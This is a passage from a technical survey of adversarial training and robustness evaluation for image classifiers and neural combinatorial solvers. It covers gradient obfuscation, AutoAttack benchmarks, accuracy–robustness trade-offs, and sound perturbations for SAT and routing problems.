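Thresholds suit MNIST because its digits are nearly black and white. Colour photographs have no such gap between light and dark, which may partly explain why the CIFAR-10 result was so much lower. Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory". The most robust networks now reach about 75%.

### Why weak attacks flatter defences

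The MNIST network was 93.2% accurate under PGD with 40 steps and one start. Giving the attack more steps and more starts lowered the same network's accuracy to 89.3%. Any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The same reasoning applies to adversaries that generate whole instances.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss an attack finds the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Chance variation in the test images can make any measured error too high or too low, but an attack's failure to find the worst-case input can only make the error under attack too low. A defence can therefore improve its score either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for the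 attack to find.

To tell these apart, Uesato and colleagues used an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients. It evaluates the loss at pairs of nearby points in random directions and estimates the slope from the differences. Under this attack, one defence, which removed suspected perturbations from photographs before classifying them, fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%. Another, PixelDefend, fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed at about 47%.

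Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reached the same conclusion with different attacks. They examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they left attackers without a useful gradient to follow. Some defences processed the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran that operation as normal, but computed gradients as if it returned the image unchanged. Other defences made random changes to the image or the network, so they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients, and their attacks did not reduce its accuracy under attack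 below 47%.

A test result is suspect if a one-step attack beats a multi-step attack, if a larger ε doesn't make an attack more successful, or if an attack with no limit on ε ever fails. Mądry and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a result of Shaham and colleagues, who reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 under FGSM. An adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be that robust. However, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a defence that shows none of these warning signs may still be obfuscating its gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences.

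An attack may also be weak because it maximises the wrong quantity. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the trainer and the adversary shouldn't share one loss function. Cevher, a co-author, gives an example with four possible labels and a picture of a dog. One perturbation makes the network assign 49% to dog and 51% to cat, so it misclassifies the picture. Another makes it assign 26% to dog and 24% or 25% to each other label, so the answer is still correct. The standard training loss depends only on the probability of the right label, so it is higher in the second case (1.35 against 0.71). An adversary that maximises this loss perfectly would choose the perturbation that doesn't fool the network. Robey and colleagues' adversary instead maximises the difference between the highest score of any wrong label and the score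 of the right one, while the trainer still minimises the usual loss.

### Hard in general, workable in practice

Mądry and colleagues concluded that the min-max problem is tractable in practice. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves what sounds like the opposite for smooth functions that are neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising player, as is typical with neural networks. The theorem concerns finding an approximate stationary point, which is a weaker requirement than finding the best solution. At such a point (θ, δ), neither player can improve at a rate above some tolerance τ by making a small allowed move. An algorithm may query the function and its gradient at any point. For some functions, every algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables,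 even if τ shrinks only polynomially as variables are added.

The task is much easier with one player. Gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point in about 1/τ² queries, because each step lowers the function by an amount that depends on the slope, and the function can't fall forever. With two players, no quantity is sure to fall at every step. In the earlier example with loss θδ, the adversary raises δ while θ is positive. Once δ is positive, the trainer lowers θ until it becomes negative, and then the adversary lowers δ. As this repeats, θ and δ keep circling the stationary point at zero.

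Adversarial training of a linear classifier can also fail to converge, even though the game between the classifier and the attacker has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and this equilibrium is robust (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023, *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*).

Cycling is a weakness of particular methods, and others can solve simple cases such as θδ. The 2026 theorem, however, covers every method that works through queries. For the proof, Bernasconi and colleagues constructed functions in which any approximate stationary point reveals the solution to one of two hidden puzzles: finding values consistent with every gate of a logical circuit, or finding a point that a certain map barely moves. Both are known to require exponentially many queries.

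Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when the algorithm has the full description of the function. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The most famous is finding a Nash equilibrium. An efficient algorithm for min-max problems would therefore solve all of these too. Unlike the query bound, this result about computing time depends on the assumption that PPAD problems are hard.

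Daskalakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, had already reported hardness for games in which one player's choice can restrict the other's. Adversarial training has no such restriction, because the allowed perturbations are the same whatever θ is, and the 2026 results extended hardness to this case. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness even for functions as simple as quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

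The hardness theorem doesn't contradict the experiments, because it is about finding θ and δ that are stationary together, while the 100,000 restarts tested only the inner maximisation, with θ fixed. The inner maximisation is a one-player problem, and even in the worst case it takes only about 1/τ² queries to reach an approximate stationary point. The experiments also showed that these points had similar losses for the networks and images tested.

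The theorem also concerns the worst functions that can be constructed, which may not include image classifiers, so success on a handful of classifiers doesn't contradict it. It isn't known whether the problem stays exponentially hard when τ is fixed while the number of variables grows.

Adversarial training can also succeed without reaching a stationary point. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and then measured how often attacks succeeded against the finished network. The loss can fall and attacks can fail even if θ and δ never settle. Conversely, a stationary point may not be robust at all. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which the adversary picks u between −5 and 5, and the loss at the stationary point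 is u²/2. An adversary that follows the gradient stays at u = 0 because the slope there is zero. The loss at that point is 0, but moving to either end of the range would raise it to 12.5.

Some min-max problems have enough structure to avoid the exponential bound. Dong and colleagues prove that a gradient method finds an approximate stationary point in roughly 1/τ² steps if, among other conditions, the adversary's slope changes fast enough near the points where it is zero, which rules out flat regions. They suggest that bounded adversarial training may often qualify, because the loss tends to be still rising outwards when a perturbation reaches the edge of the ball. But their conditions for bounded perturbations require a loss without kinks and a set with a curved boundary, which excludes ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ ball.

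## What bounded training achieves and what it costs

No theory predicts how robust a trained deep network will be, so researchers have to measure it. Most use RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, meaning accuracy when an attack alters every test image. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes instead of 10) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

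### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Each ranking fixes the perturbation set and tests every network with the same four attacks, a suite called AutoAttack. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published it in 2020, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual training loss. The other raises the score of a wrong label relative to the right one, measured so that rescaling the network's outputs doesn't weaken the attack. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients. An image counts toward a network's score only if all four attacks fail.

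Users don't have to choose any settings, which removes one common way of testing a defence too gently. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found that robust accuracy was lower in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built rival suites from a larger pool of attacks and tested them on 30 robust networks. On 13 networks not used to design the suites, their largest suite lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average under the standard ℓ2 limits. Under the standard ℓ∞ limits, it did slightly worse than AutoAttack. The ℓ∞ scores are therefore probably close to what known gradient attacks can achieve. But every attack in the new pool follows gradients, so the comparison provides little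 evidence about defences that obfuscate gradients.

The best CIFAR-10 score at ε = 8/255 in VanillaBench is still the 75.28% mentioned earlier, and Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. The record network comes from *MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), who did no new adversarial training. They froze the weights of a network with 73.71% robust accuracy from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), and added a step inside it that replaces any value close to its usual average with that average. They reasoned that such small variations carry little information about the label but that an adversary can exploit them.

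The added step raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points and barely changed clean accuracy. However, no gradient passes through the values it flattens, so Amini and colleagues added it only after training. Some of the gain could therefore come from making adversarial examples harder to find. The Square attack partly guards against this because it doesn't use gradients.

### The loss of clean accuracy

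The record robust network classifies 93.6% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness rarely show this loss of accuracy, because they compare new robust models with older ones.

VanillaBench compares all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary ones, in four settings. Its reference points include the best and the median ordinary model on public leaderboards, the best ordinary model available in the year the robust model appeared, and an ordinary network of the same architecture. The table shows average clean accuracy and the average gap, in percentage points, to two of these references.

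| Setting | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since that model may also have a better design. Matching the architecture removes much of this difference, but for 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. Among exact matches, the average gap is 7.92 points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 4.04 under ℓ2, and 13.96 for CIFAR-100, where only ten models remain. All the ImageNet matches were already exact.

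The gap between these models and ordinary networks might have been wider if both had the same training data. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting had extra training data, and the ordinary networks of the same architecture generally did not. The ordinary networks might have done better with it.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Bunzel credits Tsipras and colleagues with showing in a 2019 theoretical analysis that the trade-off is inherent. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose labels are +1 or −1, equally often, and each input has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time. Each input also has 900 weak features, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so the sign of the average gives the correct label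 99.9% of the time.

If an adversary can shift every feature by up to 0.2, it can turn each 0.1 into −0.1, and the averaging rule is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. More data wouldn't help, because the adversary can remove all the information in the weak features by shifting them by just 0.1. No classifier can therefore have a robust accuracy above 90%.

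Others think clean accuracy and robustness can be reconciled. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that this depends on defining robustness properly, and several groups have narrowed the gap with better training. Results on CIFAR-10 partly support them. With a larger network and 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Those figures are about 6 and 28 points higher than those of the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, which was tested against a weaker attack in 2017. Much of the early loss in accuracy therefore came from limited data, capacity and training methods.

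The hybrid system MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes within 4.27 points of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the smallest gap in its setting. So some of the remaining loss is avoidable too, but how much is unclear. The example with weak features proves that a trade-off is unavoidable for some data, but photographs may resemble that data only partly.

### What more scale can buy

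To find out how far scale could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the resulting losses. With perfect synthetic images, two of their three formulas reduce to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains.

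The formulas were useful in the short run. They indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters then beat it by about one point with the same amount of computation.

The fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will eventually level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times the number that the best network used. This forecast extrapolates very far from the data and assumes the same kind of network and training method, so a better method could change it.

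Bartoldson and colleagues also examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified each altered image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

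Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so those images account for just over a quarter of its failures. If people were right on every image the network got right, they would average 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, close to the predicted plateau. However, the attack targeted the network, so this figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. The study was also small, and the researchers served as its judges.

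Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often each of six kinds of alteration, such as geometric masks, random changes and artistic styles, made a model misclassify an image it had got right. Ten times as much training data lowered this rate by about 3.2 points, and a model ten times as large by 13.4. Their fitted line for data falls from about 36% at the smallest training set to 23% at the largest. Model size may explain some of that drop, because the larger datasets tended to go with larger models.

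Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better. These results concern alterations that don't adapt to the model, so they are not evidence that scale alone protects against an adversary who searches for the worst change.

### Outside the training set

Adversarial training gives no guarantee about changes outside S(x), where robustness is often much lower. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 and measured 49.86% robust accuracy within that set. They then let the adversary choose between the original set and one other kind of change. Accuracy fell to 28.73% when ε rose to 12/255, to 20.89% with an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, and to 2.28% with small spatial distortions, which move pixels instead of changing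 their values.

Spatial changes do so much damage because a small movement can change pixel values greatly. If a black area borders a white one, moving the edge by one pixel changes some values by 255, but the network has trained only against changes of up to 8. Rotating an image also moves its edges. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary rotations and shifts fooled leading classifiers.

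Recolouring didn't lower the accuracy of Dai and colleagues' network, but their attack allowed only limited colour changes. In another study that Zimmerli and colleagues cite, larger changes to hue and saturation, with brightness preserved, cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks to below 10%. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. This made it more robust to patterns of other shapes, but not to new colours.

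A network can also be robust in one norm and weak in another. The table gives the accuracies that Scionis and colleagues measured under AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The first two networks have the same architecture and come from the same group.

| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
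| All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

A stronger ℓ∞-trained network, by Wang and colleagues, shows the same pattern. Its accuracy is 67.8% under ℓ∞ attacks, 71.1% under ℓ2 attacks and 11.3% under ℓ1 attacks. Talluri reports a smaller average drop across ten ℓ∞-trained networks, 23.5 points from ℓ∞ to the worst norm, but used only one ℓ1 attack.

A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations can be weak against ℓ1 perturbations even when their total change is smaller, because they can concentrate it in a few values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ∞ adversary that shifts each by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96. An ℓ1 adversary limited to a total of 12 can change 12 values from zero to full intensity. Each of those changes is over 30 times the largest one used in training.

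An obvious response is to train against several norms at once. Researchers usually measure the result by union accuracy, the share of images on which every attack fails. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. It is therefore at most 35.5% for the network trained on all three norms. The network trained only on ℓ2 does better in every column, though the two networks differ in more than their training norms.

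Dai and colleagues tried to make networks robust to changes they were not trained on by adding a penalty on how far apart the network's outputs can be for two inputs in the same S(x). Accuracy against spatial distortions rose from 2.28% to 25.33%, and accuracy against all the tested changes together rose from 1.10% to 14.72%. Accuracy within the original set stayed almost the same, but clean accuracy fell from 85.93% to 72.73%.

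Even within one norm, the choice of the perturbation limit ε affects which defence looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

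## What the bound is for

The limit ε serves two purposes in adversarial training. It keeps the correct answer known, because if a slight change can't turn a 3 into anything else, the trainer can reuse the original image's label. It also keeps the altered input close to the data, and so, hopefully, close to the inputs the model will receive in use. For photographs, a single number serves both purposes, which makes them easy to confuse. For many mathematical problems, however, a computer can work out the correct answer after an alteration of any size, so the bound is needed only to keep the input close to the data.

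### Keeping the label correct

Carlini and colleagues note that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes a small change doesn't alter the true class. A large enough ε breaks this assumption for every image. With ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an adversary can turn every image into the uniform grey mentioned earlier. The training formula then counts "3" as the right answer if the grey image started as a 3, and "7" if it started as a 7. A classifier can give only one answer to one image, so with ten equally common digits its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

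Some labels stop being correct well before that point. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, but that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer fit their original label even at the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or about 0.03.

Sometimes the altered image clearly belongs to another class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A classifier that has learned to ignore such changes still labels the image a 3, and an ordinary robustness test would count this as a success. Tramèr and colleagues call the new image an invariance adversarial example, because the true label changes while the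 model's prediction stays the same.

Sometimes no single ε can include the images that share x's label and exclude those that don't. Suppose the nearest image with a different label is at distance 5 from x, while another image at distance 8 has the same label as x. Training with ε = 4 may leave the classifier wrong on the image at distance 8, while training with ε = 8 pushes it to give the wrong answer at distance 5. Photographs have this problem under the usual distance measures. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding random noise that nobody would notice.

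A better distance would place each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had the distance could classify any image of a digit by finding the nearest of ten labelled examples, one from each class.

Researchers tested how often changes to MNIST digits within a bound ε would lead people to label them differently. They wrote a program that altered digits using similar training images from other classes, and one researcher also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. With ε = 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%. With ε = 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

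One of the tested networks, by Zhang and colleagues, came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. Both sets of images were designed to change the correct label, so these figures don't estimate accuracy on typical altered digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is wrong for some of these images.

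Training against larger changes made this problem worse. When changes of up to 0.3 led people to relabel an image, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues never did. The standard test set doesn't reveal the problem because its digits are all centred and straightened, which leaves out many images that people could read. Within MNIST, for example, having many bright pixels is a fairly reliable sign of an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4, but it is of little use for recognising handwriting in general. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, their networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still did worse than an ordinary network.

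Large changes can also alter the correct label outside images. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examines synthetic networks of connected nodes, where a known rule generates both the labels and the connections. In one setting, an adversary could change as many of a node's connections as the node had, plus two. For 99.4% of the nodes, some allowed change altered the correct label. This could be checked only because the rule was known. Photographs have no such rule, so a trainer would need human judges to label them after a large change.

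### Keeping inputs realistic

Whether ε also keeps the inputs realistic depends on what people send to the model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. Spammers often create their images from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

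An ℓp ball excludes many changes that are hard to see, such as moving a photograph sideways by one pixel. The ball is therefore too small to cover realistic attacks, and its shape doesn't match them.

Carlini and colleagues agree that such limits don't match real threats well but still find them useful. A precise limit lets researchers compare defences. A model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, although passing this test is much weaker evidence that a model would withstand them.

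With malware, a bound can serve one of its two purposes without the other. An attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like, and the label "malicious" stays correct as long as the program still does its harm, even if almost every line is different. Limiting the number of changed lines would therefore not make us more confident in the label, though it might still describe what a lazy attacker would do.

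### Changes with a provable answer

For some mathematical problems, we can prove that the answer after a change is correct. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, used this to attack neural solvers, which are networks trained to solve problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Their adversary looks for

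max over x̃ in S(x) of L(θ, x̃, ỹ)

where x̃ is the altered problem and ỹ is its own correct answer. Unlike the fixed label y in the image formula, this answer may change along with the problem.

Geisler and colleagues call a set of changes sound if the correct answer is provably known after each change. Running an exact solver on each altered problem would meet this requirement, but could take far too long because the problems they study are NP-hard. They therefore looked for changes whose effect on the answer is easy to work out from a solution to the original problem.

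Their first problem, satisfiability, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Take

(v1 ∨ v2 ∨ ¬v3) ∧ (v1 ∨ v3)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in it is a literal. The formula is true if every clause contains at least one true literal. One solution makes v1 true, v2 false and v3 true.

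For a satisfiable formula, the adversary may add or remove any literals as long as the known solution still makes at least one literal in each clause true. In the first clause, only v1 is true, so the adversary can delete v2 and ¬v3 but must leave v1 unless it adds another true literal. In the second clause, both literals are true, so it can delete either one. The result might be (v1) ∧ (v3), which fixes the values of v1 and v3, whereas the original formula has several solutions. We still know without any search that the new formula is satisfiable.

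The rule is cautious and excludes many satisfiable formulas. Deleting v1 from the first clause would give (v2 ∨ ¬v3) ∧ (v1 ∨ v3), which the known solution no longer satisfies. Setting v1 true and v3 false still satisfies this formula, but finding that out takes a new search. With three variables, two clauses, and no variable used twice in a clause, there are 676 possible formulas, counting the order of the clauses, and all but six are satisfiable. Starting from the known solution above, the rule allows 361 of them.

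If the formula is unsatisfiable, the adversary can delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, because removing options can't make a clause easier to satisfy. It can also add or change clauses if it leaves intact a group of clauses that can't all be satisfied together. For example, no added clause can make (v1) ∧ (¬v1) satisfiable.

The second problem is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Adding a city usually changes the best route, and in general the new route is hard to find. Geisler and colleagues prove an exception. Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the best route, and the adversary adds a city Z. The detour from visiting Z between them is

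distance(P, Z) + distance(Z, Q) − distance(P, Q)

If this is smaller than the detour between any other pair of cities, the new best route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

For example, suppose four cities form a square with 4 km sides, and a fifth is added 1 km outside the middle of one side. Visiting it between the two nearest cities adds 0.47 km. The next smallest detour is 1.96 km, from visiting it between opposite corners. The best route therefore grows from 16 km to 16.47 km.

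To prove this, suppose a better route visited Z between some other pair, R and S. Removing Z and joining R to S would leave a round trip through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best route. The supposed route is therefore at least as long as the old best route plus the R–S detour. But inserting Z between P and Q adds a smaller detour to the old best route, so the supposed route can't be better. The adversary can repeat the procedure to add more cities, checking the condition each time.

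### Attacks on neural solvers

Geisler and colleagues tested these changes on NeuroSAT, a neural network that reads a formula as a graph linking literals to clauses and predicts whether the formula is satisfiable. They trained it on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. A literal is either in a clause or not, so there is no gradient to follow unless the attack temporarily lets each link have any strength between 0 and 1. After each gradient step, the attack projects the result back into the allowed set, as PGD does. Finally, it converts the strengths into probabilities and samples actual formulas from them.

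NeuroSAT was correct on 79% of satisfiable formulas. When the attack could change up to 5% of the literals, a single gradient step cut accuracy to 26%, and the full attack cut it to below 20%. Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy only to 74%, and it took about 9,500 random attempts on average to match one optimised attack. Changing 0.2% of the literals was enough to push accuracy below 50%.

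Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deleting literals fooled the network in about 30% of cases. A likely reason is that NeuroSAT outputs "satisfiable" only when it finds a solution. An adversary can keep the network from finding a solution that exists, but can't add one to an unsatisfiable formula.

The altered formulas were difficult for NeuroSAT in particular, not simply harder problems. Glucose, a conventional solver, took about as long on the altered satisfiable formulas as on the originals, and less time on the altered unsatisfiable ones.

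Networks for the travelling salesperson problem were also fragile. One network decided whether 20 to 40 cities had a route within a stated length. When such a route existed, adding five cities made the network wrong in most cases. Another network produced routes through 20 cities. With five more cities, its routes were on average over 2% longer than the best possible. On unmodified problems, a simple rule that repeatedly inserts the farthest city into the route produces routes 2.3% longer than the best possible.

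Geisler and colleagues then tried adversarial training on NeuroSAT, giving the trained network ten more passes through the data with 5% of the formulas altered by the attack. They lowered the limit on changed literals in satisfiable formulas from 5% to 1% because the higher limit had harmed training. The table compares the result with ordinary training and with ordinary training on 10% more formulas. SATLIB and UNI3SAT are external benchmark collections.

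| Test formulas | Ordinary | 10% more data | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| SATLIB | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| UNI3SAT | 86.0% | 85.1% | 86.9% |

The gains are modest, and the network remains easy to fool. But clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy. The network also improved on formulas much larger than any in its training set. The exception is SATLIB, where performance dropped, but results varied so much between training runs that the drop may be due to chance. Some of the improvement could come from longer training, since the adversarially trained network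 made 17% more passes through the data.

### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Geisler and colleagues argue that, with sound changes, there is no inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their argument builds on work by Suggala and colleagues, and it needs four premises:

1. The changes are sound, so the adversary never presents a problem with a wrong answer attached.
2. The problem alone determines whether an answer is right. A formula is either satisfiable or it isn't, so a perfect solver makes no mistakes. If several routes tie for shortest, the loss must treat them as equally good.
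3. The original problem is itself one of the allowed inputs, so the worst-case loss can't be lower than the ordinary loss.
4. The model has enough capacity, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the right answer on every original and altered problem.

The first, second and fourth premises imply that some solver has a worst-case loss of zero, so any solver that minimises the worst-case loss also reaches zero. The third premise implies that its ordinary loss is zero as well, so the most robust solver is also one of the most accurate.

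The second premise fails in the earlier example with 900 weak features and one strong one, where the label followed from the features only with some probability and the adversary could remove most of the evidence for it. An adversary that alters a formula can't remove the evidence, because the new formula still contains everything needed to determine its own answer. The first premise fails for image classifiers with a large ε, since some altered images have the wrong label.

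The argument also depends heavily on the network's capacity. Suppose a small network can learn only two rules. The first is right on 95% of the original problems and 50% of the attacked ones, and the second is right on 90% of the original problems and 80% of the attacked ones. The trainer then has to choose between accuracy and robustness, even though every label is correct.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, show that networks like NeuroSAT do lack this capacity in general. Such a network starts with the same numbers for every literal and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours in the graph. Consider these two sets of conditions on three variables:

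- x1 = x3, x1 ≠ x2 and x2 ≠ x3
- x1 = x3, x1 ≠ x2 and x2 = x3

Making x1 and x3 true and x2 false satisfies the first set, while the second is contradictory. When the two sets are written as formulas made of clauses, every literal appears in exactly two clauses, and each clause has two literals. All the literals therefore have identical surroundings and keep identical numbers after every update. The network must give both formulas the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong regardless of how much adversarial training it receives.

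More elaborate graph networks can separate these two formulas, but Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that those networks can't separate some other pairs. They also note that, under common assumptions in complexity theory, graph networks can't decide satisfiability in general, even where they can tell the formulas apart. In their experiments, random formulas like those used to train neural solvers were mostly distinguishable, while some industrial ones were not. The capacity premise may therefore be closer to true for the formulas Geisler and colleagues trained on than for the ones engineers need to solve.

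The argument is correct, but it only rules out a conflict that comes from the task itself, like the one in the weak-features example. A particular network may still face a trade-off, and even if a perfect setting of its parameters exists, gradient descent may not find it.

### Choosing how far to go

When the correct answer can be computed, even a large change to the input doesn't make the label unreliable. Any list of clauses is a valid formula and any set of cities has a shortest route, so a changed problem still has a correct answer, unlike the grey image. Geisler and colleagues therefore treat the size of a change as a measure of how far the test problems may differ from the training problems. The trainer can then choose a limit to suit the intended use. A firm that delivers in one town may care only about routes similar to last year's, whereas the developer of a general-purpose solver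 wants it to solve unfamiliar problems too. The limit may also depend on what the network can learn, as when Geisler and colleagues reduced theirs from 5% to 1%.

Some attacks already have no explicit limit on distance. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked neural solvers for multi-objective routing and packing problems. Their attack changes a problem instance in the direction that raises the solver's loss, then rescales its numbers to a valid range. This resembles PGD, but the rescaling only keeps the instance valid and doesn't pull it back towards its starting point.

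The attack doesn't need to know the best solution either, because its loss compares the cost of a solution with the average cost of the solver's other solutions to the same problem. Liu and colleagues measured the damage against conventional algorithms. They then trained the solvers on an equal mix of ordinary and hard problems, which improved results on hard problems and on kinds of problem absent from the ordinary training data.

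The search still starts from randomly generated problems and follows the gradient, so it may never reach some problems that are very different from its starting points. That is acceptable if the aim is to do better on a wider range of problems, but a guarantee for every possible instance must also hold for the problems the search misses.

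## Classifiers facing arbitrary inputs

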